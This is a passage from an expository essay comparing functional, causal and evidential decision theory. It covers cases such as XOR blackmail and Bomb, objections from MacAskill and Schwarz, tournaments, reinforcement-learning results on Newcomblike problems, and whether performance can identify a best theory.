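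The third problem, XOR blackmail, separates FDT from EDT but not from CDT. "XOR" is a logician's term for "one or the other but not both". An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who never errs or lies finds out whether the rumour is true and what she would do on receiving a certain letter, which asks for $1,000. He sends it only if exactly one of these is true:

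- she has no termites and will pay;
- she has termites and won't pay.

Suppose that one house in ten has termites. Her losses are as follows:

| | No termites (0.9) | Termites (0.1) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay on getting the letter | gets the letter, loses $1,000 | no letter, loses $1,000,000 | $100,900 |
| Would refuse | no letter, loses nothing | gets the letter, loses $1,000,000 | $100,000 |

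Someone who has received the letter can be certain that she has no termites if she pays and that she has them if she refuses. EDT therefore recommends paying. CDT and FDT recommend refusing, because paying can't get rid of termites. The tickle defence doesn't help EDT here, since paying would still be good news to an agent who knows her own desires perfectly.

### Imagining a different output

To get these results, a follower of FDT has to imagine her decision function giving a different output. Suppose she is looking at two full transparent boxes. Her function has one output for "I see a full box" and another for "I see an empty box". She uses what she sees to identify which output she is now choosing, but not to rule out the possibility that the box is empty.

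First she supposes that her output for a full box is "take one". The predictor worked from a model of her, so there is a 99% chance that he foresaw this and filled the box, in which case she gets $1,000,000. There is a 1% chance that he got it wrong and left the box empty, in which case her output for an empty box applies and she takes the $1,000. Her expected payoff is $990,010.

Next she supposes that the output for a full box is "take both". There is now a 99% chance that the predictor left the box empty, which gives her $1,000, and a 1% chance that he filled it, which gives her $1,001,000. Her expected payoff is $11,000, so she takes one box.

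In the second calculation she imagines a box that is probably empty, although she can see the million in it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this is odd, but they think CDT is odd in the same way. A causal decision theorist who has received the termite letter would say that if she had paid, she would still have had termites and would also have lost $1,000. But then an honest and infallible predictor would have sent a false letter. They think followers of both theories have to imagine something impossible, and that FDT's followers get better outcomes by doing so.

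Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, denies that CDT has to suppose something impossible. A causal decision theorist who is going to take both boxes can consider taking one by imagining that her decision function returned "one box" and that the predictor made a mistake. This scenario is impossible if the predictor is infallible, but not if he is right 99% of the time. FDT's supposition is mathematically impossible even with a fallible predictor.

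### Being the right kind of agent

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it would be strange if the correct theory of rationality didn't produce the best results. They say that followers of all three theories would be glad to hear that their daughter followed FDT, and that it would be odd to hide decision theory textbooks from her for fear that she would come to believe the correct theory and do worse.

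The philosopher William MacAskill replies, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, that what we should hope for depends on her circumstances. If she might have a gene that causes both smoking and cancer, he would hope that she followed EDT, since that would be good news about her genes. If he knew she didn't have the gene, he would hope that she followed CDT and enjoyed smoking. A defender of FDT can reject the first example, because it counts good news as a benefit. But MacAskill also objects more generally that CDT and EDT are standards for assessing acts, and a way of thinking can be good for someone to have without being such a standard. The best way of thinking for a human being would probably be a set of rough rules of thumb that doesn't resemble any of the three theories.

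Schwarz makes a similar objection with a blackmail case. Suppose a man has done something that would ruin him if it became public, and he can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, and the man will never face anything like this again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse rarely receive such demands. Schwarz finds this insane. He writes that not being blackmailed "isn't on the table", since the man has already received the demand.

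Whether FDT recommends refusing depends on how reliable the blackmailer is. In a version Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, the blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens harm worth $1,000,000. If he mistakenly blackmails 0.09% of people who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so FDT recommends refusing. If he makes this mistake with 0.11% of them, refusing costs $1,100 and FDT recommends paying. If he demands only $1 and threatens the same harm, FDT recommends refusing only when his error rate is below one in a million. A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that Schwarz had overlooked this. Schwarz replied that his objection requires only that some blackmailer could be reliable enough for FDT to recommend ruin over paying $1.

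Schwarz accepts that followers of FDT do better in one sense, because they face fewer blackmailers. But among people who have already received the demand, followers of CDT do far better. He thinks the first comparison would matter to an engineer designing an agent to do well over its whole life. It doesn't determine what someone who has received the demand should do, just as the usefulness of Parfit's drug didn't make the drugged man's behaviour rational.

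The engineer could also change what the agent wants. If the man were so proud that he would rather be ruined than give in, he would refuse under CDT, and blackmailers would leave him alone. If the twins cared about each other's payoffs, they would cooperate. The same commenter complained that this gives up the distinction between goals and strategies, since an agent who wants money would get more of it only by coming to want something else.

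A proud and caring causal decision theorist would still take both transparent boxes, but Schwarz thinks such situations almost never arise. Yudkowsky and Soares think problems of this general kind are common, because people often act on predictions of what others will do. They expect such problems to become more common with artificial intelligence, since programs are easier to copy and often easier to predict than people. In another of their examples, ten people can each pay $1,000 to vote, and each will receive $1,000,000 if all ten vote. Under CDT, each votes only if she already expects the other nine to. If all ten know that they all follow FDT, each can reason that the others will decide as she does, so they all vote.

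MacAskill suggests using CDT to assess both acts and kinds of agent. Defecting can then be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though it is right to be a cooperative person, for example because others can recognize cooperative people and will offer them more opportunities. This won't satisfy a follower of FDT who wants the same answer for acts and agents, but it accounts for much of the appeal of cases such as Parfit's hitchhiker.

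### A son who owes his existence to FDT

FDT also tells an agent to consider what would follow if the function had a different output when other people used it. Schwarz thinks this leads to worse results than considering only her own dispositions. He imagines a man deciding whether to have children. The man knows that children would make his life miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, the man would probably never have existed, so FDT recommends having them. A follower of CDT in his place would have no children and a much better life.

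Defenders replied in the comments that the father can't have faced the same choice. The son's reasoning depends on his father having used the same theory, so the father could reason the same way only if the grandfather had used it too, and so on back. Schwarz answered that the son only needs some reason to believe the choices were the same. That seems enough to set up the problem, though it's hard to be sure what FDT implies without a rule for working out what else would have been different.

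The case may also count as unfair, since the son's life depends on what his father did. But in the twin prisoner's dilemma, which is one of FDT's successes, each twin's payoff also depends on what the other does. A defender of FDT who excludes the son's case as unfair therefore needs a definition of fairness that still allows the twin case.

### A bomb in the left box

MacAskill thinks a decision theory should at least meet a condition he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this condition, an agent who is certain what each option would bring should choose the one with the highest utility. He uses his best-known case against FDT, Bomb, to argue that FDT violates this condition.

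An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of the agent and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times. The predictor left a note explaining that the prediction was Right and that the bomb is therefore in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, so her choice can't affect anyone else or influence future predictions.

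CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking Left, even though the agent then burns to death to save $100, because if her function returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have taken Left too, and there would be no bomb.

Defenders calculate the expected loss from the point of view of someone who hasn't yet seen the boxes. An agent who would take Right on seeing the bomb almost always loses $100. An agent who would take Left almost always finds no bomb and loses nothing, but dies once in a trillion trillion times. By this calculation, taking Left is better unless dying is worse than losing $100 trillion trillion. If the predictor erred once in a million times, that threshold would fall to $100 million.

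Abram Demski, commenting on MacAskill's post, argues that this is the right standpoint. He prefers to discuss updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT that chooses a policy, meaning an act for each thing the agent might observe. It assesses policies by the agent's prior, her probabilities before observing anything. Demski thinks that a decision problem should always specify how agents come to be in it, and that we should judge agents by how they do over that whole process. In Bomb, the process almost never puts a bomb in front of someone who would take Left.

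MacAskill objects that a prior can be out of date. Suppose someone used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tried both and prefers hummus. By her prior, avocado seems the better choice, yet she should obviously choose hummus. Demski replies that the best policy by her prior is "choose whichever I turn out to like", which gives her hummus. The reply works because her policy doesn't affect what she learns about sandwiches. In Bomb, the agent's policy is connected with what she sees, so the best policy by her prior can require an act she now knows will kill her.

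Some defenders compare the agent to a gambler who loses a bet at extremely favourable odds and then complains that making it was irrational. But the gambler can't withdraw his bet, whereas the agent can still take Right. Defenders will say that if she were going to take Right, the predictor would have foreseen it. That is true, but someone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't think this matters once she has seen the bomb.

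The objection doesn't depend on the predictor making a rare mistake. The Substack essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* describes a predictor who puts everyone to sleep and wakes only those who, he predicts, will painfully cut off a leg thirty years later for no benefit. He is right 99.9% of the time. If waking up is valuable enough, FDT requires someone who has been awake for thirty years to cut off her leg. The person harmed is an ordinary follower of FDT about whom the predictor was right. The case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, with waking up in place of the rescue and a leg in place of $1,000. Anyone who would pay the driver but keep the leg therefore needs a reason other than the value of being the kind of agent who pays.

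### What the simulation saw

Another commenter on MacAskill's post points out that Bomb doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty Left box, it would have taken Left. In that case, a real agent who sees a bomb knows that the predictor made a mistake. Her choice on seeing a bomb had no influence on the prediction, so FDT also recommends Right. The objection therefore works only if the simulation saw a bomb. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* avoids the ambiguity by stipulating that the predictor foresaw what the agent would do on seeing a bomb.

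On that version, an agent who sees a bomb may wonder whether she is the simulation. If she is, taking Left harms nobody and saves the real person $100. This reasoning could make Left seem less absurd, but the commenter notes that it works only if she cares about the real person. Neal's argument for one-boxing with a near-perfect predictor required the same assumption. It also required the simulation to be conscious, which *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* rules out by stipulation. A defender of FDT who relies on these assumptions can justify taking one box in Newcomb's problem without FDT.

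### Which predictors count

MacAskill also objects that a predictor doesn't need to model anyone's reasoning. For example, it might only ask where people come from, because Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both. The most natural reading of FDT treats this correlation like the one between smoking and cancer and recommends taking both boxes. Demski suggested that defenders could accept this recommendation. MacAskill thinks FDT would then lose much of its motivation, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

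*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* defends one-boxing on the assumption that the agent and the predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure. That assumption is reasonable for a predictor who runs a simulation, but not for one who asks about nationality. Neal's realistic predictor is of the second kind, since it sorts people by education, height and birthplace, so FDT would presumably recommend taking both boxes, as Neal does. Neal and FDT also both recommend one-boxing when the predictor simulates people in detail, though Neal reaches that answer through CDT. If he is right about both kinds of predictor, Newcomb's problem with an opaque box gives no reason to replace CDT with FDT.

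MacAskill next considers cases in between. Suppose a physical process, like the lesion, makes some people likely to take one box and also puts money in their opaque boxes. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose the process works through another person, who looks at it to see who will take one box and then puts money in their opaque boxes. FDT presumably recommends taking one. We can imagine a series of cases in which this other person understands less and less of what she is doing. Somewhere in the series, a tiny change must switch FDT's advice, and MacAskill finds it implausible that such a change could matter so much.

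A sudden switch in a theory's advice isn't a problem in itself. EDT's advice switches when the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%, for reasons that are well understood. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model weakens the connection between choice and prediction without removing it, so FDT could have a similar threshold. But EDT's threshold applies to the predictor's accuracy, which we can estimate by counting correct predictions. For FDT, we would need to measure how far the prediction depends on the agent's function, which we can't do by counting correct predictions.

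It may not be clear when two things compute the same function. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same there as here, the calculator computes the negative of each answer, but if the foreigners use it to mark positive numbers, the calculator computes the same function as ours. He thinks the physical facts don't determine which function it computes, or whether the agent and her simulation compute the same one.

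A commenter on *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* answers that the two calculators run the same algorithm with different labels, and that the philosopher David Chalmers has proposed a way to tell when physical systems do this. But MacAskill had anticipated replies of this kind. He says that on most accounts of computation, one physical process runs many algorithms at once, and that if part of the American economy happened to match the agent's decision function, FDT would require her to imagine the economy changing along with her choice.

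### Attempts to make the theory precise

Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem of imagining a different output technical, not philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and that people can often tell when someone is predicting them. Schwarz asks whether FDT's outputs for other problems would stay the same if it gave a different output for one decision problem. If they would not, FDT could recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

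According to *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, attempts to supply the missing rule turn FDT into a form of EDT. The obvious rule evaluates each output by how much the agent would expect to receive if she learned that her function returned it. This gives definite answers, but it counts every correlation. Suppose a gene makes people likely to take both boxes, and the predictor looks only for the gene. Learning that her function returns "one box" would make the agent more confident that she lacks the gene and that the opaque box is full. The rule therefore recommends taking one box, although FDT is supposed to ignore such correlations.

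A second rule would count only correlations with the outputs of other algorithms. This excludes an ordinary lesion, but the essay describes a case where an algorithm checks whether someone has the lesion and, if so, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. The agent's output is then correlated with that algorithm's, so under this rule she should not smoke, even though smoking is still harmless. To exclude this algorithm but include Newcomb's predictor, a defender needs to explain why the predictor's output depends on the agent's decision function while this algorithm's output is only correlated with it.

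This argument doesn't prove that no rule could work. A defender could say that the lesion-checking algorithm responds to the lesion and would do the same whatever the agent's function returned, while the predictor responds to a model of that function. This distinction is the intuition behind FDT, and it is clear how to apply it when the model is an exact copy. For less exact models, we still need to know how much of the agent's reasoning a model has to reproduce.

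The definition of "fair" has the same ambiguity that Bales found in "make a difference". Schwarz points out that if "depends" in the definition is read evidentially, EDT will often do better than FDT, and if it is read causally, Newcomb's problem isn't fair. He grants that on another reading, followers of FDT do better in many fair problems, though not all. But he thinks defenders have tailored that reading to their theory.

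Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, makes a similar complaint about Levinstein and Soares (2020). Sjölander quotes their verdict on Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus, that "EDT gets these cases right, while CDT gets them wrong", and objects that they give no formal reason for it. Sjölander says the same of Joyce's conviction that CDT is right about Newcomb's problem, and thinks that claims about which theory performs better are little more than opinions until someone defines performance.

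## Whether performance can be measured without assuming a decision theory

The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld, who devised the two-box sale with Conitzer, argues that decision theorists have no agreed measure of which theory performs better, even in a single problem, and that agreeing on one would probably be as hard as agreeing on a decision theory. It is fairly easy to find the theory that scores best on a given plausible measure, and also fairly easy to find a measure that favours a given plausible theory.

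A defender of FDT replied that payoffs are a clear enough measure and that we could even run the experiment. It would put 1,000 people, half of them with termites, through XOR blackmail. The predictor would demand $1,000 only from people who have termites and will refuse to pay, or who have no termites and will pay. The defender expected the results to show plainly that EDT gives the wrong advice.

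Suppose that half the people in each group would pay, and that termites cost $1,000,000 as before:

| | Average loss among all 1,000 people | Average loss among those who got the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay | $500,500 | $1,000 |
| Would refuse | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |

Averaged over everyone, people who would refuse to pay do $500 better than people who would pay. Among people who got the letter, those who pay do $999,000 better on average than those who refuse. An evidentialist will use the figure for letter recipients, because only they have the evidence that the agent has when she decides. So the experiment wouldn't settle the dispute, because we would still have to decide whose losses to average.

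### Different experiments on the same problem

MacDermott and colleagues describe how a researcher would estimate the quantity each theory maximises. For EDT, she only has to watch similar agents face the same problem and record what they choose and receive. For CDT, she has to assign acts at random, in a way no predictor could foresee. She could also assign decision rules at random before the prediction, much as Greene proposes.

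The twin prisoner's dilemma, where each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, shows that assigning rules can mean two things. The experimenter can change how one twin decides and leave the other alone, or she can change them both. In the table, we assume that half the opaque boxes are full when she assigns acts, and that half of the twins she leaves alone cooperate:

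| What the experimenter does | Newcomb's problem: one box / both | Twins: cooperate / defect | Theory with the same advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches what people choose | $990,000 / $11,000 | $1,000,000 / $1,000 | EDT |
| Assigns acts | $500,000 / $501,000 | $500,000 / $501,000 | CDT |
| Assigns a rule to one agent | $990,000 / $11,000 | $500,000 / $501,000 | CDT applied to rules |
| Assigns a rule to everything that decides as the agent does | $990,000 / $11,000 | $1,000,000 / $1,000 | FDT |

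All these figures can be correct at once. A causal decision theorist can accept that the one-boxers we observe are richer, and an evidentialist can accept that people forced to take both boxes gain $1,000. Each theory does well in the experiment that matches its own way of supposing an act, so anyone who chooses one experiment as the test has already adopted one theory's way of supposing.

The last row is also hard to turn into an experiment. If the twins are two copies of one program, we can change the program before anyone copies it. But when two people merely reason in similar ways, nobody can say what else to change along with the agent's rule. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that a follower of FDT can't yet find out what she needs to know, even in principle. They suggest a substitute that conditions on the agent's rule, as EDT conditions on her act. We could estimate this substitute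 by observation alone. They think it disagrees with FDT only in cases that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion.

Some problem descriptions don't give every agent a score. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts a million dollars in the second if and only if he expects the agent to take one box. An agent who takes one box when the million is missing and both when it is there will prove him wrong whatever he predicts, so he can't be 99% accurate about her. Meacham proposes banning such agents. MacDermott and colleagues instead have the predictor foresee what she would do on seeing a full box, and they recommend treating every accurate prediction as depending on the agent's rule rather than her act. Their approach gives every agent a score, though a causal decision theorist can still insist on scoring acts.

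### Kollin on what counts as an agent

Sylvester Kollin objects to comparing winnings for a different reason. He thinks FDT and CDT disagree about what an agent is. CDT treats an agent as a particular physical thing, while FDT treats an agent as an algorithm, so anything running the algorithm is the same agent. This difference fully explains why followers of FDT cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma, since they regard what both twins do as their own choice. Kollin therefore thinks they face a different decision problem from followers of CDT, and that comparing the two groups' winnings isn't meaningful.

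He illustrates this with an invented "genetic decision theory", which treats people with the same genes as one agent. Identical twins who follow it both cooperate, so they end up richer than twins who follow CDT, but nobody would conclude from this that an agent is a set of genes.

Critics answered that genetic decision theory is wrong about twins, who often make different choices. If one twin followed it and the other followed CDT, the first would cooperate and the second would defect. One critic thought CDT makes a similar mistake in Newcomb's problem by assuming that the agent has no copies. Kollin accepts the point about twins but says it supports him, because the genetic view then fails by predicting badly, not by earning too little. He also denies that CDT has to get any facts wrong. A causal decision theorist can know that the predictor is running an exact copy of her and still ignore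 the copy, because she has no causal influence on it.

Kollin seems right about the twins, but his objection doesn't cover all of FDT's successes. When both boxes are transparent, agents who follow FDT do better because they choose as if they hadn't yet seen the million. The version of CDT that chooses rules as if the agent hadn't looked also recommends taking one box, and it treats the agent as an ordinary physical thing. The disagreement in this case is about whether to decide as if one hadn't looked, which Kollin agrees is a proper question for decision theory.

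### What "winning" could mean

In 2024 Jesse Clifton and Anthony DiGiovanni, who work on AI safety, made a broader criticism that covers beliefs as well as choices. They had often heard that we should adopt whichever decision theory or way of forming beliefs wins. They argue that every clear reading of "winning" either permits a very wide range of beliefs and choices or sets an aim that we can connect with the agent's real goals only by adding substantial assumptions.

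Avoiding sure losses has the first fault. Someone who is 99% confident that it will snow in the Sahara tomorrow, and 1% confident that it won't, is safe from any Dutch book. People can even avoid sure losses without precise probabilities. They can consider several sets of probabilities, rule out any plan that does worse than some alternative on all of them, and follow one of the plans that remain.

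Long-run success has the second fault. For some repeated choices, mathematicians have found methods whose results are certain to approach the best possible. But these methods need many attempts and feedback on each one. Clifton and DiGiovanni want to know how to keep advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe, and a mistake there might leave no second attempt.

A method's good record isn't enough to justify relying on it. Going with one's gut, for example, works fairly well for judging people's characters and badly for picking stocks, and we can roughly explain why. To rely on a method's record, we need to believe that whatever made the method succeed is still at work. If our only reason for believing this is that our way of forming beliefs has a good record, we need a further reason to trust *that* record, and so on.

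Some people instead reject a theory because its advice seems wrong. Clifton and DiGiovanni reply that these people are no longer judging the theory by its consequences. They conclude that we also need principles we accept for other reasons, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses.

One reader complained that nobody thinks avoiding sure losses is enough to determine what a person should do. That may be true, but Clifton and DiGiovanni were also answering people who say we can choose between CDT, EDT and newer theories by seeing which gets the most utility. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to saying this.

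Another reader objected that an agent's choice can affect which situations she gets into. On this view, leaving $1,000 in a transparent box can count as winning, because people who would take it rarely see the million. But a causal decision theorist denies that the choice affects this once the boxes are filled. The objection makes "winning" more definite by assuming the kind of dependence that FDT relies on.

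Lukas Finnveden suggested that avoiding bad plans may give more guidance than Clifton and DiGiovanni allow. Suppose an adviser can't tell whether a charity does more good than harm, but can read a short report that will count for or against it. She can recommend giving only if the report is favourable, and adjust the sum so that the expected donation stays the same. This moves money from cases where the charity looks worse to cases where it looks better, so it seems to be an improvement even though she can't say whether donating is good. Clifton and DiGiovanni's side replied that research has other effects, which may leave her unable to say whether doing it is better than not doing it. This is a fair point about real research, but it doesn't apply if she already has the report.

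Finnveden also asked what happens if an agent with imprecise probabilities makes a new plan at every step. The answer was that she can suffer a sure loss unless she rules out plans that looked bad from some earlier standpoint. So even the permissive reading of "winning" requires her to take the past into account, as Thornley's policy for incomplete preferences does.

### Whether a theory recommends its own adoption

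We could avoid choosing an outside measure by asking whether each theory would recommend itself, a test that Yudkowsky and Soares think CDT fails.

Suppose a causal decision theorist can decide at noon how she will make all her later choices. She will face two Newcomb problems tomorrow. One predictor scanned her this morning, and the other will scan her this afternoon. She gains by making herself a one-boxer for the afternoon predictor, as with the one-boxing treatment described earlier, but she can no longer affect what the morning predictor did. Under CDT, she should therefore become someone who takes one box from the afternoon predictor and both from the morning predictor.

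So CDT recommends neither itself nor FDT. If both predictors used a model of how she decides, a follower of FDT would take one box from each. The rule that CDT recommends depends on when she adopts it, and it treats two equally reliable predictors differently for that reason alone.

EDT instead recommends that the agent become a one-boxer in both problems, because learning that she was about to do so would be good news about the morning prediction too. But EDT doesn't always recommend continuing to follow EDT. MacDermott and colleagues point out that, before facing a problem with two transparent boxes, followers of EDT and CDT would both bind themselves to leave the $1,000, because the predictor would then probably fill the second box.

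In each case we evaluated the possible successors by the theory's own way of supposing, so we can't use the test to compare different ways of supposing neutrally. A theory can also pass the test trivially. For example, a theory that says only to take the leftmost option and never change how one decides recommends itself in every situation, but that is no reason to follow it. Failing the test might still count against a theory, though Parfit, as described earlier, denies even that.

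### Tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod held tournaments in which computer programs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. Someone suggested to Kollin that we compare decision theories in the same way, by placing agents that follow each theory in a simulated world with predictors, blackmailers and stranded hitchhikers.

*How can we compare decision theories?* explains that no program in Axelrod's game gets the best possible result against every opponent. A program that ever cooperates does worse than it could have against an opponent that always defects, and one that begins by defecting does worse than it could have against an opponent that cooperates until the first defection and defects from then on. The best program therefore depends on which others have entered.

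The same piece argues that decision theories are in a similar position. Suppose that in any given problem, one theory recommends act A and another recommends act B. A predictor simulates the agent in that problem and then offers her a choice of two envelopes. The right one contains $1,000. The left one contains $1,000,000 if the simulated agent chose B, and is otherwise empty. Only followers of the theory that recommends B can leave with $1,000,000. Another predictor could reward A instead, so we can call one theory better than another only for some class of problems.

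Yudkowsky and Soares would exclude these envelopes as unfair, because the payoff depends on what the agent does in a different problem. Others replied that an agent who knew what the simulation was for would have taken that into account, or that she should use her probabilities for meeting each kind of predictor. Using those probabilities is reasonable, but the result then depends on them. If each predictor pays $1,000,000 to anyone who names his favourite colour, "red" is a good answer only if enough predictors like red.

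Even without such strange predictors, the mix of problems can change the ranking. Suppose a tournament contains only the original Newcomb problem and the XOR blackmail problem in which one house in ten has termites. A follower of EDT gains $979,000 more than a follower of CDT per Newcomb problem, and loses $900 more on average per blackmail problem. EDT does better overall if there are up to 1,087 blackmail problems for each Newcomb problem. Beyond that, CDT does.

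FDT would win this tournament with any mix of the two problems, since its followers take one box and refuse to pay. That counts in its favour for someone who wants to enter a program. But we could add problems like the one in *On Functional Decision Theory*, where a follower of FDT has children, though they make his life miserable, because his father faced the same choice and also followed FDT. Kollin points out that followers of FDT would end up with less if the simulated world contained enough of these problems.

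Any tournament also depends on a choice of how to measure performance, whichever decision problems it includes. The organiser assigns each player a program at the start and adds up all the results that follow, so the score measures the effects of assigning a rule. A causal decision theorist can agree that FDT would be a good program to enter and still think it gives bad advice to someone looking at two full boxes.

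Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues propose a related test for learning programs in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They run a program through a set of environments that can simulate it and respond to what it would have done. They argue that a program must reflect on itself to do well on average across many such environments, so they use its score to estimate its capacity for self-reflection. The score depends on which environments are in the set, and a high score doesn't show that the program chooses rationally.

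### Learning from reward

Perhaps nobody needs to choose a decision theory. We could build a program that starts without one, reward it for its results, and see what choices it ends up making. People who propose this often expect the program to learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem, because one-boxing earns more money.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) showed that this depends on what the predictor foresees. The paper studied programs that estimate the reward from each act, usually choose the act with the highest estimate, and occasionally try another. In its version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows how likely the program is to take one box, but not what it will do on a given occasion. If the program takes one box with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability. The opaque box holds 10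 when full, and the transparent one always holds 5. One-boxing gives an average reward of 10p, and two-boxing gives 10p + 5.

Suppose the program takes one box 99% of the time. It then gets an average of 9.9 when it takes one box and 14.9 when it experiments with taking both, so it starts to take both more often. The predictor responds by filling the box less often, and both averages fall, but taking both boxes always yields 5 more. If the program's behavior settles, it will always take both boxes and get 5 a round, whereas a program that always took one box would get 10.

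Bell and colleagues proved that, in general, such a program can settle only on a policy whose acts are all optimal *given that policy*, provided that it never stops experimenting, its estimates become accurate, and it increasingly chooses whichever act looks best. Philosophers call these policies ratifiable, and some causal decision theorists think rationality requires them. In Newcomb's problem, always taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy. But if the program stops experimenting early enough, it may keep taking one box forever because it never learns that taking both would pay more.

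Some programs never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A program that nearly always picks the city with the higher estimate can't do this, so it keeps switching between them. Programs that choose more evenly when their estimates are close often do better. In a version where dying in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0, those that became decisive slowly enough reliably learned to go there two-thirds of the time, which is also the best policy. But Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three acts in which even these programs almost never settle. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the program's probabilities, with a loss counting ten times as much as a win, their simulated programs went round in longer and longer cycles.

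The result about Newcomb's problem depends on the predictor being unable to foresee the program's random acts, so it doesn't show that experience favours CDT. When the program tries such an act, it is running an experiment with randomly assigned acts, and its results match what a causal decision theorist would expect. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of the problem, the predictor foresees the act itself with some fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably. The reward then depends only on the act, and the same kind of program would learn to take one box. Other researchers found that programs that estimate the reward from whole policies settle on the policy with the highest evidential expected utility.

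Bell and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers can't tell which it has chosen. Careful driving will probably look better, because it prevents accidents and takes only a little more time. But once many such cars are on the road and everyone knows they are careful, people may cut in front of them, making journeys much longer and removing some of the safety benefit. The daily experiment correctly measures the effect of an act, but not the effect of the policy the manufacturer has to choose.

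*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the result of Bell and colleagues as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. Its agents compare options by the lowest expected reward they consider possible for each. As the title indicates, they do better than classical RL agents in the worst case, but worst-case performance is another measure that someone has to choose.

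The reward can also have a decision theory built into it. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) found that simple programs learned to maximise expected utility in versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, and concluded that what they learn depends crucially on what we reward and how. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent who wants only a high score from an overseer. If the overseer calculates the score as an expected utility, the agent is guided by both her own decision theory and the overseer's. Suppose the overseer can't see into the opaque box. If he uses EDT, he will give one-boxing a score of 990,000 and two-boxing a score of 11,000. If he uses CDT, he will always score two-boxing 1,000 higher. Either way, an agent who learns to get the highest score learns to follow the overseer's theory.

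### Whether there is a best theory to find

*Decision Theory Anti-realism* concludes that there is probably no fact about which decision theory is best. It compares the dispute to an argument about the best programming language rather than one about the chemical structure of benzene. It lists eight things that "better" could mean. One is how well an agent would do if a miracle overrode her programming at the moment of choice, and this favours CDT. Another is whether people who more often choose as a theory recommends end up richer, and this favours EDT. Others include which theory an agent would benefit most from adopting, which one a programmer should build into a machine, and which one a programmer should believe in. The essay argues that once we say which question we are asking, there is nothing left to debate.

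The essay also warns against trusting our ordinary sense of what counts as a choice. Its example is a "floating decision theory", on which a man falling past the fifth floor of the Empire State Building should float gently to the ground. He would do very well if he could, but floating isn't an option. The essay claims that Newcomb's problem has a similar fault, since a reliable prediction makes it physically impossible for the agent to choose otherwise. One commenter replied that anyone who really could float should do so, so the case shows nothing wrong with the theory. The comparison is also weak because the man can't float however much he wants to, while nothing stops the agent from picking up the second box if she decides to.

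Another commenter compared decision theory to chemistry before anyone knew about molecules. Metalworkers, cooks and alchemists each had useful ways of thinking about materials, and none may have seemed best until chemists found a far better one. Decision theory has made similar progress with probability and expected utility, so it may make more. The reply was that chemistry had a clear purpose, such as making useful materials, and that people who argue about what is rational often don't have one in mind. A third commenter noted that computer scientists can prove that some models of computation are more powerful than others, even though they have many models. But they can do so because they agree on what "more powerful" means.

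The list of meanings shows that performance alone can't identify the correct theory, but it doesn't show that there is no correct theory. A causal decision theorist can say that she was asking what the agent has most reason to do, not which theory performs best in some experiment. She thinks the answer depends on what the agent can bring about. Anti-realists will ask what makes this true, and she can't answer them by pointing to winnings.

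The different measures also agree about many bad theories. Suppose the agent could take only the transparent box. That would always pay $1,000, while taking both boxes never pays less and sometimes pays $1,001,000. A theory that recommended taking only the transparent box would do worse than two-boxing in every experiment in the table above. So we can rule out some theories by their results without first choosing between CDT, EDT and FDT.

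Derivations face a similar difficulty. Joyce's axioms single out one theory only when we add a premise about how to suppose that an act is performed, and people accept or reject that premise largely according to the theory they favour. An anti-realist can also ask what makes it true that rational preferences must be transitive, and we can't answer her with a proof that assumes transitivity. Clifton and DiGiovanni think we can still compare principles by reflecting on which ones we find compelling, as people do in ethics, whether or not any facts make those principles true.

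But a derivation makes a disagreement easier to locate, because its premises are written down. A two-boxer can accept Joyce's axioms, reject conditional probability as a guide to choice, and know exactly where she disagrees with an evidentialist. Someone who hears that one-boxers "do better" has to work out which experiment the speaker means before she can tell whether she disagrees.
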